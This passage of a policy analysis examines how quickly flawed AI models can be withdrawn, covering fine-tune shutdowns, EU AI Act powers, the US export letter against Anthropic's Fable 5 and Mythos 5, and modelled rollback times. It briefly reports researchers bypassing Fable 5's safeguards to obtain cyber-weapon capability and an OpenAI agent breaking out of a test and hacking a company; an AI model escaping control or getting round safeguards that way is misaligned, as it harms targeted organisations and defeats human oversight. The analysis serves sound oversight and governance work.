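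These methods look most promising for a small correction that leaves the rest of a model almost unchanged. They are less likely to help a customer move from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's recommended replacement, which may have a different internal design. Customers don't have the weights of either model, so OpenAI would have to do the work, and it has announced no such service. AWS tells Bedrock customers that migration "will not happen automatically".

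### What the host can switch off

The long schedules for fine-tunes are a commercial choice. Fine-tunes on Microsoft's cloud run on servers that Microsoft controls, so the company can refuse requests for them as it can for any other model. Microsoft's emergency-retirement clause doesn't exempt fine-tunes. If OpenAI used its safety exception to retire a base model early, the fine-tunes built on that model would end early too.

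If customers' fine-tunes are adapters, the host can stop them all at once by taking the shared base weights out of service. Blocking only the base model's name wouldn't be enough, because customers call their fine-tunes by other names. Fine-tunes stored as full copies of the model take more work to withdraw, because the host has to find each one.

The host should have the records to identify fine-tunes of a flawed model. In one Gemini API customer's error report, for example, the tuned model's entry listed its base model and creation date. But a fine-tuned model can itself be trained further. Google Cloud lets customers continue training a model they have already tuned, and Microsoft lets them copy one to other regions and subscriptions, then train and deploy the copy separately. A host that searched only for models trained directly from the flawed base could miss these later versions, so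 it has to trace each model back through all its earlier versions.

Customers would lose more from the withdrawal of a fine-tune than from that of an ordinary model, because they can't get the same fine-tune from anyone else. A host therefore has reason to hesitate if the flaw is mild or disputed, but it could disable a customer's fine-tune the same day if the flaw is grave. If a customer had downloaded a base model and trained it on its own computers, only that customer could turn the fine-tune off.

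## Whether a government can compel withdrawal

A company may decline to switch off a flawed model even when it can. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic declined until it received a written order. The European Commission has an explicit legal power to have a general-purpose model taken off the EU market. The US government had no equivalent power, so it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Neither route gives officials control of the servers, so they have to act through a company, and the law doesn't always let them direct an order to the company that runs a particular copy.

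### The Commission's power over models

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as the claims software an insurer builds on it. Duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties also cover providers that offer a model only inside their own product. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model generally counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that others can use, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

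Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request that the provider comply with its ordinary duties, such as keeping technical documentation. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale damage from the most capable models, the Commission may request measures to reduce that risk.

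Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a "request". The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Act is less clear about what the Commission must establish before it requests a withdrawal. Article 93 requires an evaluation only for risk-reduction measures, so on a literal reading the Commission could request withdrawal whenever it was "necessary and appropriate". But a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, presents withdrawal and recall as ways of enforcing providers' obligations. A provider could use this recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Article 94* page, to argue that the Commission must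 first show a breach. If the insurer's model only left exclusions out of claims summaries, the Commission might struggle to show either a breach or a systemic risk.

### Withdrawal and recall without a definition

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to prevent its supply on the market, and recalling it means trying to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled (*Article 3*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The Commission would presumably give the words similar meanings for models.

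When a toaster is faulty, a withdrawal means shops stop selling it, and a recall means the manufacturer asks buyers to return it. The distinction is less clear for a hosted model. If each request counts as a new supply of the model, a withdrawal would cut off existing customers too. If the model was supplied once, when the customer signed up, a withdrawal might only stop new sales, and the Commission would need a recall to cut off existing customers. The Commission could avoid this dispute by naming the model versions and services that must stop.

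Both definitions cover measures "aiming" at a result. If the same approach applied to models, a provider might satisfy a recall by seriously trying to disable every copy, even if some still worked afterward. This matters most for downloadable weights.

### How quickly the Commission could act

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could skip it if a model were helping people attack hospitals.

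Providers also have procedural rights borrowed from an older EU regulation on product safety. *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, to give the company at least 10 working days (about two calendar weeks) to respond before the measure is taken.

A fine would take much longer. The Commission must first send the provider preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that thought the Commission was wrong could keep serving the model in the meantime, but it would risk a larger fine, since the Commission considers how long an infringement lasted when it sets the amount.

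Detailed rules for evaluations and fines came into force on 10 August 2026. They cover independent experts and the access providers must give, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The law firm CMS noted that the Commission could ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure under the draft. Such access could help the Commission judge a disputed flaw without relying on the provider's tests.

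The Commission doesn't appear to have made any provider withdraw a model yet. It has had the power for only a few months, and providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with their duties. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by then, but Microsoft will still be running customers' fine-tunes of both.

### Resellers and customers who modify a model

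Article 93 applies to providers. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Anthropic is the provider of Claude. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock but sells it under Anthropic's name, so AWS probably isn't a provider of Claude.

AWS doesn't clearly fit the Act's definition of a distributor either, because that definition covers companies that supply AI systems and doesn't mention models. Someone could argue that Bedrock's combination of model, filters and software is itself a system. Even if that argument succeeded, the Commission could not use Article 93 against AWS as a distributor.

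| Company | Probable position under the Act | Can the Commission send it an Article 93 request? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude | Provider | Yes |
| AWS, for Claude on Bedrock | Reseller, not the provider | Probably not |
| Amazon, for its own Nova models | Provider | Yes |
| Insurer with a small fine-tune | User or builder of an AI system | No |
| Company that retrains a model on a very large scale | Provider of the modified model | Yes |

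The EU has given the Commission power over a model's developer, but not clearly over another company that runs a copy of the model. If the Commission asked Anthropic to withdraw a Claude model, Anthropic could stop the copies it operates, but it would have to ask AWS to stop the one on Bedrock. Their contract would determine whether AWS had to agree.

Customers who fine-tune a model rarely become providers. Under an indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a customer becomes the provider of the modified model if fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification. Customers often can't find out how much computing power the original took. If the original is a model with systemic risk, they can then use a threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

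A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 500 pairs of letters and summaries, each pair 2,000 tokens long. Three passes through the data make 3 million tokens. The training takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is nearly two million times that.

The insurer therefore doesn't take over responsibility for the model, and a request about its fine-tune would have to go to someone other than the insurer. The Commission could ask OpenAI to stop a base model and every variant of it that OpenAI hosts. It is less clear whether a request to OpenAI would cover variants that customers trained on Microsoft's cloud. If the request named only the base model, a host that kept its fine-tunes running might claim to have complied.

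National authorities have separate powers over AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 83*, they can restrict, recall or withdraw a high-risk system if its provider fails to correct certain formal faults, such as missing documents. This could stop one company's recruitment software, for example, but not other products built on the same model.

### The US letter of 12 June

The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, and Commerce doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China. Those letters usually concerned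 particular customers that might be involved in weapons work, whereas the one to Anthropic covered foreign nationals everywhere.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by people in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, or why the restriction should also cover a Canadian insurer. Commerce also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

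The order's effect was broader than its terms. Under the export rules, "foreign national" excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States but includes companies incorporated abroad. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government didn't order a general shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to check each user's status, it could have kept serving American customers.

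The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but other companies had reason to act on it. US export rules forbid knowingly helping others break them, so AWS had a legal reason to cut off Fable 5 in addition to Anthropic's request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to look for internal tools through which foreign employees could still reach the models, including tools connected through a managed service or a second platform, and to record when they had suspended access and which model they had used instead. An American insurer with a few foreign employees might therefore have had to disable its own application if a reseller had left the model running.

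### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law fits a model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic gave a copy to a foreign engineer in California, the law could treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that a control on the weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the model.

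The rules might also cover the model's answers. They define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. Rozenshtein considers this argument plausible, but Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce imposed its requirement on the two models without mentioning particular answers. An answer that no one has requested yet also looks like "potential access" to technology, which Commerce has said is not enough.

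The government's most difficult claim is that using the model is itself an export. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't cover it.

The government could respond that foreign competitors can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing hosted models to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rule on deemed exports still exempts finished programs. If that possibility doesn't make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation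 should make a hosted model controlled technology.

These arguments make the letter's legal basis doubtful, though a court could still accept it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers were protected "informational materials". The government lifted the controls a week later, which may make a ruling less likely because there is no longer an order to overturn. Anthropic complied immediately, which suggests that a provider receiving a similar letter would probably obey first and sue afterwards.

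### The government's case and Anthropic's objection

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein quotes. He said a trusted partner had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and obtain the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or remove the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

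Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also said that such letters, unlike ordinary licence applications, don't need review by other departments. When asked who had analysed the risk, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yet Anthropic reported that researchers from the same centre had called Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

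Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On the night of the order, it complained that it had received no specific written explanation and only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay that also asked for independent assessment and protection against political favouritism.

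The concern about favouritism had some basis. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that in February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the government was punishing Anthropic, since the bypass was real and Amazon had reported it. But without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether another provider would have received the same order.

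Tech Jack Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group in Congress raised similar questions on 18 June, asking Commerce for its legal and technical reasons for the controls. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

### How the order ended

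The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's terms, under which organisations on an attached list no longer needed a licence, and nor did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Commerce could evidently write a narrower order, since this one let a foreign engineer at a listed company use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed unavailable to everyone.

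On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic built its new classifier. S&P Global called this a partial reversal, perhaps because Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more organisations.

The same day, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report significant bypasses quickly, and dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. It isn't clear whether the government required these promises in return for lifting the order. If it did, it used a private negotiation to require several things that an executive order earlier in June had only invited companies to do.

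The executive order asks developers to share their most advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. In July, Kessler told the committee that companies that didn't do so now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal". This threat may persuade providers to cooperate, but no court has clearly approved the legal theory behind it.

Congress could provide a firmer basis for compelling withdrawal. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). They acted after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and hacked a technology company. The main concern in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, is models that escape their developers' control. A flawed model on sale to the public is a different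 problem, because its provider can already switch it off.

### Deletion orders and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has made companies destroy models built with data they had obtained improperly. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and was given 90 days to delete the resulting models and algorithms. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from a diet app. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition models and to tell outside companies that had received its images to delete them too.

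None of these cases involved a general-purpose language model. But the Everalbum order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" from the disputed data, and the same wording would probably cover every fine-tune of an affected base model. Such an order would bind the company that settled, which would have to pass the instruction to its resellers, much as Rite Aid did.

Deletion is also more permanent than retirement, because the provider can't restore the model after fixing it. It would be a poor emergency measure because the FTC usually investigates for months or years before it settles a case. The FTC has used deletion mainly to stop companies profiting from misused data, so these precedents would be little help if the insurer's model gave dangerous advice but its provider had collected the training data lawfully.

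In 2024, California considered a more direct approach in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. The developer would have controlled the shutdown, so TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?* overstates the bill when it describes it as an attempt to create a kill switch that the government could use. The requirement covered only models and variants under the developer's control, so it would have excluded downloaded copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

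California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives the state no power to order a model off the market. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports may help officials learn of a flaw. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

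New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing to changes that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's reporting rules. An attorney general in either state could still ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice under general consumer law, but a judge would have to decide whether a flaw in a model amounted to such a practice.

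### Britain, China and Italy

Britain has no general law that lets a minister or regulator withdraw a flawed AI model. Its data-protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, which could shut down a chatbot whose flaw concerned privacy. That power would not cover a model that helped people write attack code unless personal data were also involved.

Chinese authorities have more direct power over AI services offered to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating it and correct the model, for instance by retraining it. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can order it to suspend the service. They can also have a foreign service blocked.

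A data-protection order can quickly take a service offline but may leave the company's models available through other products. On 30 March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information and an age check. While ChatGPT was blocked, an Italian developer launched PizzaGPT, a website that sent visitors' questions to an OpenAI model through the company's API.

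In January 2025 the same regulator issued an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, over its chatbot. DeepSeek had already released the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download. An Italian company could run those weights on its own servers without sending any data to DeepSeek, so the order didn't affect copies run this way.

### Contracts, borders and downloaded copies

A binding order gives a provider a strong answer to customers who demand their full notice period. OpenAI and Microsoft already allow themselves to shorten notice for compliance reasons, and courts generally don't require a company to provide a service that the law forbids.

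An Article 93 request may protect a provider from customers' claims less well than a binding order would, because a customer could argue that the Commission had only made a request and the provider had a choice. EU financial firms might also claim the transition period that DORA requires in their contracts for important services. A provider worried about such claims could offer the Commission a commitment to restrict the model and ask it to make the commitment binding.

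An order also shortens the argument over whether to act, which took up most of the time in June. Anthropic's preferred process would probably take longer than a private letter, because officials would have to disclose their evidence and hear the company's reply. The EU's exception for urgent cases suggests a compromise, in which an authority can act at once if necessary, as long as it gives reasons and hears the company soon afterwards. Fable 5's customers would still have lost the model suddenly, but Anthropic could have formally challenged the evidence while the model was offline.

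Borders limit an order's effect on a hosted model. The US letter stopped Fable 5 worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality. Location is easier to check, so a provider could comply with a Commission order by blocking customers in the EU and keep serving the flawed model elsewhere. The effective rollback time would then be short only in the EU, with no limit elsewhere.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can count. This seems wrong for a hosted model, because its servers are a chokepoint, which the government used successfully in June. The argument is much stronger for downloadable weights. Reddie notes that US export restrictions have so far not covered these weights because nobody can contain them once they are public.

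In 2026, EU legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. In an explanatory passage of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they expect a provider to correct a known way around its safeguards, but only through measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can block the workaround for every user, but one that has published the weights can only release a safer version and warn people about the old one.

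## How long withdrawal takes for different flaws, compared with the pace of new models

A provider can withdraw a model in a day or two in an emergency, but it can take most of a year if it keeps to its ordinary notice terms. The four cases below show what causes the difference. They all use the same invented model and the same customers, so only the flaw and the remedy change.

Providers don't publish how their traffic divides between copies, so the shares here are assumptions. The nearest public figure is for revenue, in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which reports that cloud partners brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Revenue is only a rough guide to traffic, and some of those sales come from clouds where Anthropic runs the model itself. The assumed split is half of requests to the provider's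 own service and half to a reseller that runs its own copy, with fine-tunes on the reseller's cloud handling 2% of all requests.

### Four cases with one model

Suppose somebody finds a trick that makes the model write working attack code. The provider confirms the report in 12 hours and takes another 20 to decide to withdraw the model, about as long as the decision on Fable 5 took in June. The provider's own service stops 5 hours after the decision, and the reseller's copy stops after 6. The reseller needs 24 hours to find and stop every fine-tune.

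A filter may be enough if the model instead gives out private home addresses when a user presents the request as a game. The provider takes two days to confirm the flaw, one to choose a filter, and 12 to train the filter and install it on its own service. The filter takes 18 days to reach the reseller's copy and 60 to cover the fine-tunes.

The insurer's problem takes longer to fix. The model sometimes leaves exclusions out of claims summaries, and the provider takes 30 days to accept that scattered complaints describe a real flaw. After another 30 days, the provider has a corrected version ready and gives 180 days' notice that it will retire the old one. A week later, it moves the alias to the corrected version. The reseller retires its copy of the old version 60 days after the provider does, which is close to the gap for GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud. Nobody switches early, and fine-tunes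 stop working when the reseller retires the base model.

The last case has the same flaw and dates, but the reseller keeps fine-tunes running for another year, as Microsoft does. The table shows how long each copy stays flawed, counted from the first sign of the problem.

| Copy | Assumed share of traffic | Attack code: emergency withdrawal | Home addresses: filter | Missing exclusions: ordinary notice | Missing exclusions: fine-tunes kept |
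|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's apps and aliases | 20% | 37 hours | 15 days | 67 days | 67 days |
| Provider's API, pinned | 30% | 37 hours | 15 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Reseller's copy | 48% | 38 hours | 21 days | 300 days | 300 days |
| Fine-tunes | 2% | 56 hours | 63 days | 300 days | 665 days |

The longest time in each column is the effective rollback time. The next table gives the share of traffic still served by a flawed model at four dates, and the average time weighted by traffic.

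| Case | After 1 day | 30 days | 180 days | 1 year | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency withdrawal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38 hours |
| Filter | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 19 days |
| Ordinary notice | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 235 days |
| Ordinary notice, fine-tunes kept | 100% | 100% | 80% | 2% | 243 days |

After one day, even the emergency withdrawal has reached nobody, because the provider is still deciding. The filter's figures count only requests that don't yet pass through it.

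### Which delay matters most

For the attack code, the provider's decision time matters most. If the provider decided in 4 hours instead of 20, only the fine-tunes, with 2% of traffic, would still be running at the end of the first day. But a reluctant reseller could cancel the gain. If it spent three days asking for evidence, the average withdrawal time would nearly double, rising by 36 hours.

The reseller's lag is the most important factor for the filter. Anthropic's August 2026 update to its biology classifier may have taken more than ten weeks to reach cloud resellers. If the lag here were ten weeks, half the traffic would still be unfiltered after 30 days, instead of 2%.

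For the missing exclusions, withdrawal time depends mainly on how long customers keep using the flawed model. Halving the time to detect the flaw would reduce the 235-day average by 15 days. If the provider cut its notice from 180 days to 60, the average would fall by 36 days, or by 96 if the reseller brought its dates forward by the same amount. If half of the customers on pinned versions, the reseller's copy and fine-tunes switched within a month of the notice, the average would fall by 75 days with no change to anyone's terms.

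Kim's study of public code suggests that few customers would switch so soon. A better or cheaper successor may persuade some of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new models cost less than the previous versions and produce text up to 30% faster.

Keeping the fine-tunes for another year adds little to the average here, but it would add 37 days if they handled 10% of the traffic. Moving 20% of all traffic from the reseller to the provider's pinned API would shorten the average by only 12 days.

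The model's age could matter more than any of these, because if a mild flaw is found soon after launch, the model could stay in use on Microsoft's cloud for well over a year.

### Successors released during a notice period

OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would retire GPT-5 on 11 December. The table lists the general-purpose models that OpenAI had added to its API by 24 November, and Anthropic's Fable models. It leaves out voice, image and other specialised models, and Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines.

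| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | | Fable 5 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | |
| 1 September | | Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | |
| 9 November | | Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |

OpenAI released ten models on six dates within one notice period. Fable 5 had two successors within six months of its launch.

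These releases also make long notice less useful to customers. OpenAI now recommends replacing GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released 110 days after giving notice. It recommends replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-6.1 Terra, which came out 46 days before the shutdown. A customer who started testing in June must have tested a different model, and then either moved to a model that OpenAI no longer recommends or had to test again.

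The most capable models came out less often. OpenAI's releases from GPT-5.5 in April to GPT-6.2 Astra were 76, 56 and 75 days apart, and the Fable releases were 84 and 69 days apart. The five gaps average 72 days. At that pace, about four more flagship models would come out during the 300 days of an ordinary withdrawal, and about nine before the last fine-tune stopped.

Version numbers are a poor measure of how much better each model is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the pace of improvement at Anthropic from internal data. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that combined benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). On that estimate, a 300-day withdrawal now spans as much progress as 570 days did before October 2025 (range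 450 to 840).

The uncertainty is wider than that interval. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 with other companies' models included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

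Outsiders can't check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the findings harder to verify but said many of them matched his own.

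The estimate also includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. Public models matter more for withdrawal because customers can't move to any others. An old model may therefore be falling behind its available replacements more slowly than METR's figure suggests.

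### Releasing, observing and correcting

Developers who rely on real use to reveal flaws need to deliver corrections in time to limit the harm, and to learn of each flaw before they release the next model. In the case of the missing exclusions, the provider takes 60 days to confirm the flaw and prepare a corrected version. If the first complaint came on launch day, the provider would finish 12 days before the next flagship was due at the average pace. If it came three weeks later, the next model might go out with the same flaw.

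Outside review can take even longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. The review was published on 5 November, 113 days later, which is longer than any of the gaps between flagship models above.

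Defenders of the approach can reply that a flaw in an old model matters less with each release, because newer models are more capable, and that filters can contain the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it designed Fable 5 to pass some risky questions to the less capable Opus 4.8.

The release of a better model makes an older one less of a concern when the danger lies in having the most capable model. A company competing to find new software vulnerabilities, for instance, gains little from last year's model. But an old model keeps its abilities when a better one appears. If it could help somebody break into a hospital's computers in June, it can still do so in December unless the hospital has fixed the weakness. An attacker who finds the newest model well guarded can also try older ones. In early December Anthropic listed 13 generally available models as active, and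 a provider with that many has to keep its filters working on every one.

Filters also help least when withdrawal is slowest, because they miss subtle flaws, and providers are likely to give ordinary notice before withdrawing a model for such a flaw. The delay is often tolerable, as when the insurer can check its own summaries. The approach is weakest for a flaw that hurts people but is too subtle for a filter to catch and too disputed to justify an emergency withdrawal, such as a model that occasionally suggests a slightly wrong drug dose.

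### Proposals to shorten withdrawal

The fullest set of proposals, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), predates most of these models. It was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and covers hosted models whose developers still control access. It recommends that developers require any partner holding a model's weights to comply with decisions to restrict or withdraw it. It also recommends that customer contracts allow such decisions and that uptime guarantees make exceptions for them, so that a provider isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

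The Fable 5 case left open whether a reseller must comply with a developer's request without a government order. A clause requiring Amazon to act within, say, two hours of Anthropic's request would settle that. The drawback is that one company's mistake would cut off the model on every cloud at once. Customers who chose Bedrock partly because the developer has no access to it might also object. Anthropic may find it hard to insist on such a clause because it depends on the cloud companies for computing power. Its filing for a stock market listing, quoted by Hindustan Times, describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

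Rehearsals would mainly shorten the time it takes to decide on a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write a response plan, train staff on it and decide in advance who can shut a model down. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a security team leader shuts a model down before dawn, while the chief executive is asleep, because the plan allows it. They also suggest automatic triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to stop, and cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also calls for fixed thresholds and says developers need continuous logging to support them.

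A false alarm could stop thousands of businesses, and if thresholds are too low, staff may also start to ignore the warnings. A drill on live systems would be more informative than one on paper, but it would interrupt customers. A provider could limit the interruption by refusing requests for one old snapshot for ten minutes at an announced time. This would also reveal forgotten applications that still use the snapshot, months before the real shutdown.

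O'Brien and colleagues propose that each developer keep a register of who uses a model, how they reach it, who else holds the weights and where the servers are. The provider would then know whom to contact about an isolated network or a fine-tune of a fine-tune. Keeping the register would require resellers to share information about their customers, which many customers would dislike. The register would also be valuable to a thief, because it would list every place that holds the weights.

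OpenAI's terms for preview models allow as little as two weeks' notice, and OpenAI advises customers not to build important software on those models unless they can move quickly. A provider could shorten notice for high-risk models by applying similar terms to any model with dangerous abilities, whether or not it is labelled a preview. Medical-device makers and others with slow approvals would then have to avoid those models. The provider might also give more notice than its terms require, as OpenAI did when it gave 88 days for `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`, a preview model for security work.

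Even with all these measures, the provider has a reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model, because it loses sales to less careful competitors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share the losses through a mutual insurance fund like those that shipowners use. The fund would need rules to stop a careless company from relying on the others to pay for its withdrawals.

Gradual release limits how many customers depend on a model before its flaws appear. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much software relied on either. They worry that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model that customers had built into their own products.

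Rare flaws also take longer to appear in a small release. If a flaw appears once in 50,000 requests, a pilot with 1,000 requests a day would produce it about once every 50 days, while a full release with a million a day would produce it 20 times on the first day. But the provider could end the pilot the day it found the flaw, whereas if the full release took the average of 235 days to withdraw, users would receive about 4,700 flawed answers in the meantime.

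Anthropic tried a gradual release in 2026. According to Kilo (2026), a maker of coding tools, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of security teams and critical software providers in April. Anthropic widened access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries about a week before Fable 5 went on general sale in June. Fable 5 mainly added safeguards meant for the public, which the early partners seem to have had little chance to test. Amazon's researchers found a way past these safeguards within three days.
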